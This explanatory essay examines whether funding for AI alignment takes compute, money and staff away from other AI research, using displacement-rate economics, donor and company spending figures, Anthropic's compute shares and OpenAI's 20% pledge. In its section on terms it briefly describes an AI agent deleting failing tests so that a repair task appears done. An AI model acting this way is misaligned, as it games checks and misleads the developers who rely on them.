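# Does funding for AI alignment crowd out other AI research?

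## The claim and what crowding out means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot check every action a system takes. AI companies, governments, universities and charities fund it, and alignment researchers need much the same resources as other AI researchers, such as chips, electricity, colleagues, grants and places to publish. One objection to this spending is that it has grown large enough to deprive the rest of AI research of resources. Economists call this kind of effect crowding out. In the textbook case, heavy government borrowing raises interest rates, and private firms invest less than they otherwise would. Applied to AI, the term means that spending on alignment reduces the real resources that some other use receives.

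The objection combines three claims: alignment takes a large share of AI research budgets, that money would otherwise have gone to a rival use such as building more capable models, and the rival use matters more. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the other two. Knowing that a company spends a tenth of its research budget on alignment, for example, does not show where the money would otherwise have gone or whether it would have done more good there.

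### The terms

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. If a company asks an AI agent to repair a program until all its tests pass, the agent might delete the tests that fail. This satisfies the instruction as written, but it isn't what the company wanted. Alignment researchers try to train agents that repair the program instead, and to find ways to detect when an agent hasn't done so.

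AI safety research includes alignment as well as misuse prevention, tests for dangerous capabilities, and security. For example, measuring whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen is safety research but hardly alignment research, because a chatbot that helped would be doing what its user asked.

The difference between alignment and safety matters because most published figures are for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) relays an estimate by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which covers safety work in general during a single week. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it has to do. A critic could fairly complain about such a large increase, but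 the extra computing is used to watch models at work, so the figure doesn't measure what OpenAI spends on alignment research.

Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same things faster or cheaper, such as a training method that reaches last year's test score with half the chips. The border with safety research has long been blurry. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) called the two "poorly differentiated" and pointed out that two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capability companies. A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could be budgeted as either kind of research, so any figure for alignment's share depends partly on how someone labeled the work.

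Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. They measure it in money or in chip-hours; a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 chip-hours. Research compute is the part a company uses to develop models rather than to serve customers.

### Who makes the claim

No prominent critic appears to have claimed in print, with a figure, that alignment takes a large share of AI research budgets. The closest wording comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that research on long-term existential risk "consumes a substantial portion of alignment funding". But even if all alignment funding went to existential risk, alignment could still receive very little of what the world spends on AI. Their evidence is also thin, because they looked through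 job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in late August 2025 without counting budgets or posts.

Other complaints about safety money concern influence or regulation rather than crowding out. In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks accused rich donors of buying the American public's distrust of AI. He did not say that they had taken money from AI laboratories. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes later attacks that also treat the money as a purchase of influence, and concedes that many of the groups under attack are well funded. Effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, object to regulation and to slowing down, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate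 is confusing* (2026).

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, come closer to a complaint about crowding out. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, argues that AI safety has come to overshadow AI ethics through political and monetary influence. This complaint concerns research on present harms, so it would still apply even if capability research lost nothing. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, has a narrower worry. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports his view that fear of extinction could distract from practical safety engineering, which is another part of safety work.

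A columnist remarks in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) that the volume of safety research, 30,000 papers in five years, "sounds significant". The study that prompted the column put those same papers at 2% of AI research, on a broad definition of safety.

A short 2017 piece, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, states the objection plainly in its title and answers that AI research already had something like 100 times the funding. Some critics make the opposite complaint. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports the view that the money behind scaling, which Goldman Sachs puts at more than $7 trillion over the next five years, will always outweigh the push for safety.

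### Why the size of the share does not settle it

A funder may spend a large share of its money on AI safety without crowding out other AI research. Open Philanthropy, a charity, was long the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023), it had given away about $2.6 billion, about 12% of it to AI safety. If it had dropped AI safety, the money would probably have gone to its other causes, which included global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Even if AI safety had received 50%, chip designers and capability researchers would have lost nothing, because Open Philanthropy would not have funded them anyway.

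Alignment can crowd out other work even when its share of resources is small. If a company has a fixed number of chips, all in use, and gives 1% of them to its alignment team, those chips are no longer available for anything else.

Whether alignment funding crowds out other AI research depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Budgets show only where it went, so figures on alignment's share are much easier to find than figures on what alignment displaces.

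### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the amount a rival use loses for each extra unit given to alignment. If an alignment team gets 100 more chips and capability teams end up with 60 fewer than they would otherwise have had, the rate is 0.6. A rate of 1 is full crowding out, and 0 is none. The rate can also be negative, which economists call crowding in. For example, a donor might pay for a computing cluster for alignment research and let other researchers use it at night, giving them more computing power than they had before.

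Each rival use has its own crowding-out rate. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that splits a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Each extra chip-hour for safety must come from one of the other two uses, so their rates add up to 1. If the laboratory takes it all from customers, the rate for capability research is 0 and new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. The baseline simulation assumes that full-speed development would carry a 75% probability of catastrophe. Taking compute for safety only from customers cuts that to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured them. But with any fixed stock, alignment can take compute from other uses without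 taking any from capability research.

Where buyers compete for an input on an open market, a standard piece of economics gives the rate. Think of an hour on a certain kind of chip, sold to everyone at one price p. Suppliers offer a quantity S(p), which rises with the price. The existing buyers want a quantity D(p), which falls as the price rises. At the start supply equals demand, at a quantity Q. Alignment researchers now arrive and buy a small extra amount x, whatever the price. The market clears again when

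S(p) = D(p) + x

S′ and D′ are the slopes of the supply and demand curves, and D′ is negative. A small purchase x moves the price by dp, where S′dp = D′dp + x, so dp = x / (S′ − D′). Existing buyers cut their purchases by −D′dp, which is a fraction −D′ / (S′ − D′) of x.

Slopes depend on the units, so economists prefer elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which the quantity on offer grows when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of the other buyers' demand, e_D, taken as a positive number, is the percentage by which their purchases shrink. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p/Q turns one into the other, and the share of alignment's purchase that comes from other buyers is

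e_D / (e_S + e_D)

The new buyer pushes the price up a little, so suppliers produce more and other buyers buy less. The extra production and the reduced purchases must add up to x, and whichever group responds more strongly to the price accounts for more of it.

Suppose that 100 units are on sale, that alignment buys 1, and that the other buyers' elasticity is 1.

| Supply | e_S | Price rise | New supply | Loss to other buyers | Displacement rate |
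|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1 unit | 1 |
| As elastic as demand | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 units | 0.5 units | 0.5 |
| Very elastic | 19 | 0.05% | 0.95 units | 0.05 units | 0.05 |

The formula gives a displacement rate of 1 when supply is fixed, as long as other buyers respond to price at all. It gives one half when supply is as elastic as the other buyers' demand. When supply is very elastic, as with printer paper, producers make a little more and other buyers notice no difference. An input can also move down the table over time, because suppliers who can add nothing this month may be able to add a great deal in three years, which lowers the displacement rate.

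In the fixed-supply row, the price rises by 1% and the other buyers get 1% fewer chip-hours, so their total spending hardly changes. Anyone who looked only at spending would find no crowding out, which is why the definition uses real resources rather than money.

The formula also rests on assumptions that will not always hold. It assumes a single price and a small buyer, but inside a company, where a manager hands out chips, there may be no price. It also leaves out any effect that alignment's results have on the other buyers, so it can never produce a number below 0.

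### What a small share can cost

If alignment uses 1% of a pool of resources, and all of that would otherwise have gone to the other users, they lose 1% of what they would have had. If only half would have gone to them, they lose about 0.5%. Alignment's share therefore limits how much the others can lose through the resources it uses, although it doesn't show whether alignment displaces anything. A use with a 1% share could cause the others a 10% loss only in some other way, such as by delaying their work.

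How much a 1% loss matters depends on how fast the pool is growing. If the pool doubled every year, the other users would make up the loss in a little over five days.

But 1% is an average over everybody else. If the whole unit came from university laboratories that had only 5 units between them, they would lose a fifth of their supply, while the large companies would lose nothing. A small overall loss can be a serious loss for one group, so it matters who would otherwise have got each resource.

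### Three questions for each resource

Alignment can crowd out another use of money, compute or people only if both draw on the same supply. A donation that would otherwise have paid for malaria nets takes no money from capability research. A chip in a company's research cluster does meet the condition, because either kind of research could use it. A mathematician who leaves a hedge fund to work on alignment meets it only in part, because the hedge fund loses an employee but no other AI project does.

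Asking whether the pool can grow is a looser version of the question about e_S that also covers things without a price. A conference with 100 places on its programme must turn away one paper for each alignment paper it takes, but a conference that accepts every paper its reviewers think good enough can lengthen its programme.

In a market, prices determine how resources are divided. In a charity, the donor decides, and may have ruled out capability research from the start. In a company, the executives decide. Late in 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company was tightening its safety and security before it trained its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly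 from the teams that train its models and run them for users, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Those people stopped doing their previous work, so for the moment the displacement rate inside the company was close to 1. The rate could fall if Anthropic hires replacements.

The decision-maker can also undo what a donor intends. If a charity pays for alignment work that a company would have paid for anyway, the company can move the money it had set aside to capability research. If it does, the grant increases capability research instead of alignment research, and the displacement rate is negative.

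## How much is spent on alignment research, and what share that is

No official body publishes a yearly total of spending on alignment research. Donors announce most of their grants, so their funding is easier to trace than what AI companies spend on staff and chips for this research. The companies probably now spend more than the donors.

### Money from donors and governments

Spending on AI safety was tiny until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on it in 2017. By 2022, Open Philanthropy alone was giving about $73 million a year.

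The 2023 tally that put AI safety at 12% of Open Philanthropy's giving also covered smaller funders. In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $7 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, many to individuals, gave about $5 million. The FTX Future Fund awarded perhaps $32 million between February and August of that year, then closed in November when its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt. Together with Open Philanthropy's grants, the total is about $117 million, or slightly less after subtracting money that passed between the funders.

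The same tally put the AI companies' contribution at only $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the guessed size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. The estimate is probably too low, because the big companies spend far more on computing than charities do. Still, donors probably paid for most AI safety research at the time.

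Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple gave away more than $600 million across all their causes in fiscal 2025. Global health has received the largest share of their giving so far. If AI safety still received 12%, it got about $72 million, no more than in 2022. If it received half, it got about $300 million. The actual figure is probably between the two, since *Change agents* also describes the couple as increasing their grants for work that could make AI models safer.

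Some single grants are now very large by the field's past standards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds, runs on a $36 million grant. That is about half of what Open Philanthropy gave the entire field in 2022, although the grant may well cover several years.

Tallinn's fund has grown too. Shapira, who helps choose the recipients, puts its 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* But much of what the fund supports isn't research. Its priorities include liability laws, speed limits on training runs and off switches for AI systems, and it has separate tracks for projects on freedom and fairness.

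Governments fund less of this work than one might expect. In the United States, the National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. A draft bill from two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Transformer reported that House Democrats would strongly oppose the bill and that Republican leaders were sceptical. Most of the centre's work on tests and standards is also safety work other than alignment. Britain's Alignment Project is unusual in explicitly funding alignment research.

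A rough guess at the total from outside the companies is $100 million to $400 million a year, which is consistent with the figures for the main donors. Only part of that would go to alignment research in the narrow sense.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, has published a much larger number. Her October 2026 map of the movement's funding adds up to $2.879 billion. This total combines grants from past years with commitments projected for 2026, so it doesn't measure annual spending. It also includes transfers between organisations, so the same dollar can appear more than once, and it covers a good deal besides alignment research. It may fairly represent how much money has moved through a network of organisations, which is what a critic of the network's influence would want to know, but dividing it by a year's AI spending would not give a meaningful share.

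### Donations expected after Anthropic's listing

Outside funding could soon grow a great deal. Many of Anthropic's employees and early investors hold shares that were hard to sell while the company was private, and some intend to give away part of the proceeds. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public in 2026. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects the two listings to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which Berger compared to four or five more Gates Foundations.

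This is a forecast from Coefficient's own model, and it covers everything the new donors might support, from universities to malaria nets. If 1% of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about the top of the range above. If AI safety got 12%, its former share of Open Philanthropy's funding, that would be $4.8 billion a year, at least twelve times what outside funders give now. Berger's figure is compatible with either share, so it is of very little use for estimating alignment funding in particular.

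According to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Anthropic has since gone public. OpenAI had not, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it would not list in 2026, so Berger's condition is only half met. The money will also take time to arrive, because employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares, and donors often put money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they can recommend grants years later.

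There is some evidence that Anthropic's employees have made real commitments to give. thezvi, a newsletter that reviewed the company's filing for the share sale, describes a class of employee shares that carry votes on certain matters but no claim on profits. Employees hold them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The pledged shares may not go to AI safety, though people who chose to work at Anthropic are probably more likely than most to give to it.

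The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to what it called technical solutions to AI resilience. It didn't say how much would go to each, or by when. It used "resilience" to mean protecting society from the harms of AI, much as the cybersecurity industry protects computer networks. This might include alignment research, but it could equally mean defences against hackers or engineered diseases. None of the $25 billion belongs in a yearly total until the foundation has spent it on something identifiable.

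Much of this money depends on how well AI companies do. Shapira calls Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Tuna and Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes India. Chen asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his questions thought the chance of this was "not that low" and mentioned that Claude had put it at 10%.

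Donations to AI safety and investment in AI capability are likely to rise and fall together. If donations took money from AI companies, we might expect investment to fall as donations rose, although a boom could raise both and hide some crowding out. Better evidence against crowding out is that when an employee sells Anthropic shares and gives the proceeds to a safety charity, another investor pays for the shares and Anthropic's research budget stays the same. Heavy selling could lower the share price and make it slightly more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later, but the company had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so the effect would be very small.

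### What Anthropic spends on safety

Company spending matters more for crowding out, because alignment and capability teams inside a company use the same chips. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research in the week of July 13 to 20.

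*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, by Soni for Reuters, reports that Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. The company therefore calls the 6% conservative. The rule does understate how much effort goes into safety, but it is sensible for measuring crowding out, because compute that helps capability just as much as safety hasn't been taken away from capability.

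Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, and journalists have disagreed about what it measures. Soni reports that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI rather than by people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the same reading. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This matches Soni's reading, except that "monitoring" is narrower than safety work. EconoTimes alone reports instead that AI-driven research, whatever its purpose, made up 12% of all research compute.

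The most likely reading is the one Reuters and Business Today state outright, that safety takes 12% of the compute in AI-driven research and 6% of research compute overall. Bloomberg's version fits this reading, and the EconoTimes article is weaker evidence because it appeared five weeks after the others. The two percentages are consistent as long as AI-driven research uses no more than half of all research compute. If it used more, its safety work alone would exceed the 6%. If it uses a quarter, for example, its safety work is 3% of all research compute, and the other 3% comes from the remaining three quarters, where safety's share is 4%.

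Whichever reading is right, 6% is the figure to use in an estimate because it covers research as a whole. Applying the 12% to all of Anthropic's research would mistakenly double the result. Both figures come from Anthropic itself, which plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check measures of this kind. That would make later figures easier to trust.

A percentage becomes an amount of money only with a budget to apply it to. Anthropic provided one in the S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Reuters, which reported on a draft of it, found that the company did not disclose its spending on safety. It did disclose what it paid for computing. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, broke this down for the first half of 2026:

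| Use of compute, January to June 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion (estimate) |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion (estimate) |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion |

Only the first and last rows come directly from the filing. Tom's Hardware worked out the most that free access could have cost and treated what was left as research. Applying the 6% to that remainder gives a rough cost for safety compute:

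0.06 × $5.93 billion ≈ $0.36 billion

This is about 4% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on all computing, and about 2% of its $16.29 billion in revenue over the same months.

The calculation assumes that the week of July 13 to 20 was typical, though it falls outside the half-year that the filing covers. Companies train their largest models in long runs that use many chips. If research normally uses 100 units of compute, 6 of them for safety, a big training run that adds another 50 lowers safety's share to 4%, even though the safety team still uses the same amount. The 6% figure is therefore too high for the year if that week fell between big runs, and too low if it fell during one.

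The categories may not match either, because Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which could be for accounting or marketing. If a tenth of that total had nothing to do with AI research, safety would come to $0.32 billion. If instead free access cost nothing, research would rise to $6.57 billion and safety to $0.39 billion. The calculation also assumes that an hour of safety computing costs as much as an hour of any other research computing. Anthropic uses four different kinds of chip, so safety spending would be lower than estimated if the safety team mostly got the older ones.

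These figures exclude salaries. According to Business Today, Anthropic said that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on people than on chips. A hypothetical team of 100 researchers who each cost $1 million a year would add $50 million over the half-year, which is significant next to $360 million. But capability researchers also draw salaries, so including pay for both groups could raise or lower safety's share.

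These uncertainties could plausibly change the answer by about a third, and an unusual week could change it by more, but they don't affect the order of magnitude. Annualized, Anthropic's safety compute costs about $0.7 billion. The guess in the 2023 tally for the company's entire safety effort, including salaries, was $6 million to $32 million a year. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but even the top of the old range is less than a twentieth of the new figure. Anthropic's safety compute alone now probably costs more than all the outside funding that donors and governments give the field, whereas in 2022 outside funding was larger.

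*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish a breakdown of their compute every two weeks. Its sample breakdown gives 4% of all compute to research that does little for capability and 64% to capability research, so the first kind gets about 6% of research compute. This is very close to the figures for Anthropic, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because Dean and Larsen made up the numbers to illustrate the format and may have had Anthropic's in mind.

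### Shares of different totals

Alignment's share depends on the total it is measured against, so the table compares Anthropic's estimated safety compute with three totals. The figures for Anthropic are the first half of 2026 doubled. They probably understate the full year, because the company's computing bill is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in all of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and more than that in the first six months of 2026.

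| Total | Size per year | Anthropic's safety compute as a share | Spending needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute | $11.9 billion | 6% | $1.2 billion |
| All Anthropic's compute | $17.9 billion | 4% | $1.8 billion |
| 2026 capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $725 billion | 0.1% | $72.5 billion |

The $725 billion is the Financial Times's total for what the four companies planned to spend after their first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

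Research compute is the right total for testing the claim that alignment holds back capability research inside a company, because the two compete most directly for it. It also gives the highest share. On this measure, Anthropic is not far from a 10% share, since it would only have to increase its safety compute by about two thirds. It could also reach 10% by relabeling existing work. If work that serves both purposes equally took up 8% of research compute, and the company started counting half of it as safety, the reported share would rise from 6% to 10% with no change in how the compute was used.

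Even so, research compute at Anthropic has grown so fast that a 6% share for safety delays the other teams only briefly. Tom's Hardware's estimate for the first half of 2025 was $1.20 billion, so the total rose almost fivefold in a year. The increase was $4.73 billion, some thirteen times the whole estimate for safety. If every dollar of safety compute would otherwise have gone to capability research, then at this pace of growth capability teams would reach the budget they had missed about two weeks later.

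Safety's share of total compute suits a broader complaint, that safety work leaves a company with less compute for research and customers combined. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so the chips its safety teams use could in principle have earned money. For a shareholder with this worry, the 4% share is the relevant figure. A customer might care more about how much of that capacity would otherwise have reached customers, which depends on what Anthropic's managers would have done with it.

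The broadest version of the claim is that alignment diverts money from building AI in general, so the relevant comparison is with capital spending. Anthropic's safety compute alone would understate alignment's share, because other companies also do safety research. On the generous assumption that five leading developers each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic and outside funders gave $400 million, the total would be about $4 billion a year, or about 0.5% of the four companies' capital spending. If spent entirely on alignment in a single year, Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion would be 0.4% of that capital spending, and the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion would be 3.4%.

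The comparison is loose, because capital spending pays for assets that last for years, while Anthropic's computing bill is mostly rent. Some of Amazon's spending also goes on warehouses. The two amounts also overlap, because Anthropic has committed to paying at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over several years, and those payments help fund the data centres the three companies are building. Adding Anthropic's bill to their capital spending would therefore count part of the cost of the same chips twice. Even if the total were ten times too high, alignment's share would still be only about 5%.

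The share can also be measured in compute instead of dollars. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If each of these developers used 4% of its compute for safety, as Anthropic seems to, their safety work would take less than 2% of the world total. Safety researchers at universities and elsewhere would add only slightly to this, because they have very little compute by comparison.

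On the available evidence, no reasonable total gives alignment a large share of AI spending. The critics' strongest example is research compute at Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. No comparable figure is available for its rivals, which could well devote a smaller share of theirs to alignment.

### How totals go wrong

Estimates of safety spending go wrong in a few recurring ways, and most of them make the total too large.

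People often mistake pledges for spending. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025. The money will pay for research and for building up the field, presumably over more than one year. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, covered five years. A tally that counts the whole grant in 2021 shows $11 million that year and nothing from it in the next four, although the centre may have spent about $2 million each year.

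FAR.AI's announcement also shows how double counting happens. FAR.AI's supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so adding what donors gave to what research groups received would count their grants to FAR.AI twice. Middlemen make this worse. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund, which keeps $1 million for its own costs and passes $9 million to a laboratory, the two grants add up to $19 million, but only $9 million reaches research. The 2023 tally avoided this in one case by leaving Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund out of Open Philanthropy's total.

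A careless estimate could count the AI Safety Fund twice, as company spending and as philanthropy, because AI developers and philanthropists set it up together in late 2023. The fund has more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Three of the fund's grants also show how safety work gets mistaken for alignment research, since they test for dangerous capabilities rather than alignment. One funds tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm, and another funds an assessment of the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. The third funds a study of "human uplift", meaning how much an AI system helps a person do something dangerous. A University of Toronto project on how groups of AI agents enforce rules on one another comes closer to alignment. Anthropic's 6% also includes safety work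 other than alignment.

Some organisations' spending is hard to classify as either alignment or capability research. Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, when the company presented itself as devoted to safe AI. The gift was meant to reduce the risks of AI, but it also helped to build one of the companies now leading the development of more capable AI. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says that it will make a single product, a safe superintelligent AI system, and that it works on safety and capability together. An analyst who went by the company's name would count its whole budget as alignment spending. Under Anthropic's rule, any Safe Superintelligence research that served both aims equally would count as capability work, so the company might add almost nothing to the alignment total.

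## How AI companies divide their computing power

Inside an AI company, alignment researchers share chips with capability researchers and paying customers, and a chip can serve only one of them at a time. This competition for computing power is the strongest argument that alignment research crowds out other work.

### Who gets a chip-hour

AI companies decide how many chips they will have long before anyone runs experiments on them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic attributes its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. Anthropic can't change that capacity much once demand arrives. It can rent more chips at short notice, but says these typically cost more per unit.

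Managers at OpenAI review each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024). Some of that extra compute may come from idle chips, in which case no one else loses any. If every chip is busy, a manager who grants a request has to take chips from another team or from customers.

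Anthropic's chips seem to be fully in use, since customers want more compute than it can supply. In its S-1 filing, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. "Fungible" means that one unit can replace another. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University who quotes the filing, concludes that safety research competes with capability research and customers for the same compute. Anthropic doesn't say this, but it follows if all the compute is in use and any team can use any part of it. The second condition is only roughly true, because a job written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another.

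AI companies could earn a good deal of money by using their safety teams' chips to serve customers instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on computing for paying customers. At that rate, the $0.36 billion of compute that safety work appears to have used would have brought in about $2.5 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic would have had to sell about 15% more without cutting its prices to earn that much, and it pays part of its revenue to resellers.

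But Anthropic could have made the same calculation for its capability research, which uses far more compute, and it kept those chips in research anyway. Gan infers that the company values an extra hour of research more than the revenue it would earn by serving customers. If so, chips taken from the safety teams might well go to capability research, though they might also go to customers, who are waiting for them. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't tell which use gets fewer chips when safety research gets more.

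### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to finding ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, according to the announcement as quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024). The company gave itself four years to solve the problem and announced a team for it called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike.

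The words "to date" limited the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute was growing, so the promise was smaller than it sounds. A person familiar with the team also told Kahn that nobody had explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and its total then doubled every year. A team that received 20 units a year would have had 20% of the company's compute in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. With 5 units a year, its share would have fallen from 5% to about 0.6%. So OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team a very small share of its compute by the fourth year.

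By Kahn's account, OpenAI didn't keep the promise under any interpretation. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said that its quarterly budgets were far below that level and that managers routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that it had to give up more ambitious ideas for lack of compute.

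The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever didn't come back to work after the dispute, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about chips.

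In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded their team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed eight more people who had left by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

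Most of this rests on anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike's complaint is on the record and supports the claim of a shortage, but it gives no percentage. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* gives a figure of 1% to 2% of compute, but it's a short summary of a New Yorker investigation and adds little evidence. The team was also not OpenAI's whole safety effort. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that they wanted to concentrate on testing models under development, and some safety compute may have gone to that testing.

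If Kahn's sources are right, alignment researchers at OpenAI had to compete for chips and mostly didn't get the ones they asked for. Unless those chips sat idle, other work was crowding out alignment research, which is the opposite of what critics describe.

### Gan's model

Gan's paper contains the most detailed account so far of what each side gives up. It models a laboratory over a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At each moment the laboratory gives a share x of its compute to capability research, a share s to safety research and a share i to customers. These are the only uses, so

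x + s + i = 1

For the reference case, called full speed, Gan assumes that 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

The pace of capability research depends on the compute it gets and on how good the current models are at research:

pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months. F is the level of capability reached so far, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. φ(F) is how useful a model at that level is for research, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the work on their successors. The square root means that extra compute has diminishing returns. If the laboratory halves the share for capability research, the pace falls to about 71% of its previous level, since √0.5 ≈ 0.71. This delays the end of the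 takeoff period by 4.1 months. If total compute weren't growing, the delay would be 7.5 months.

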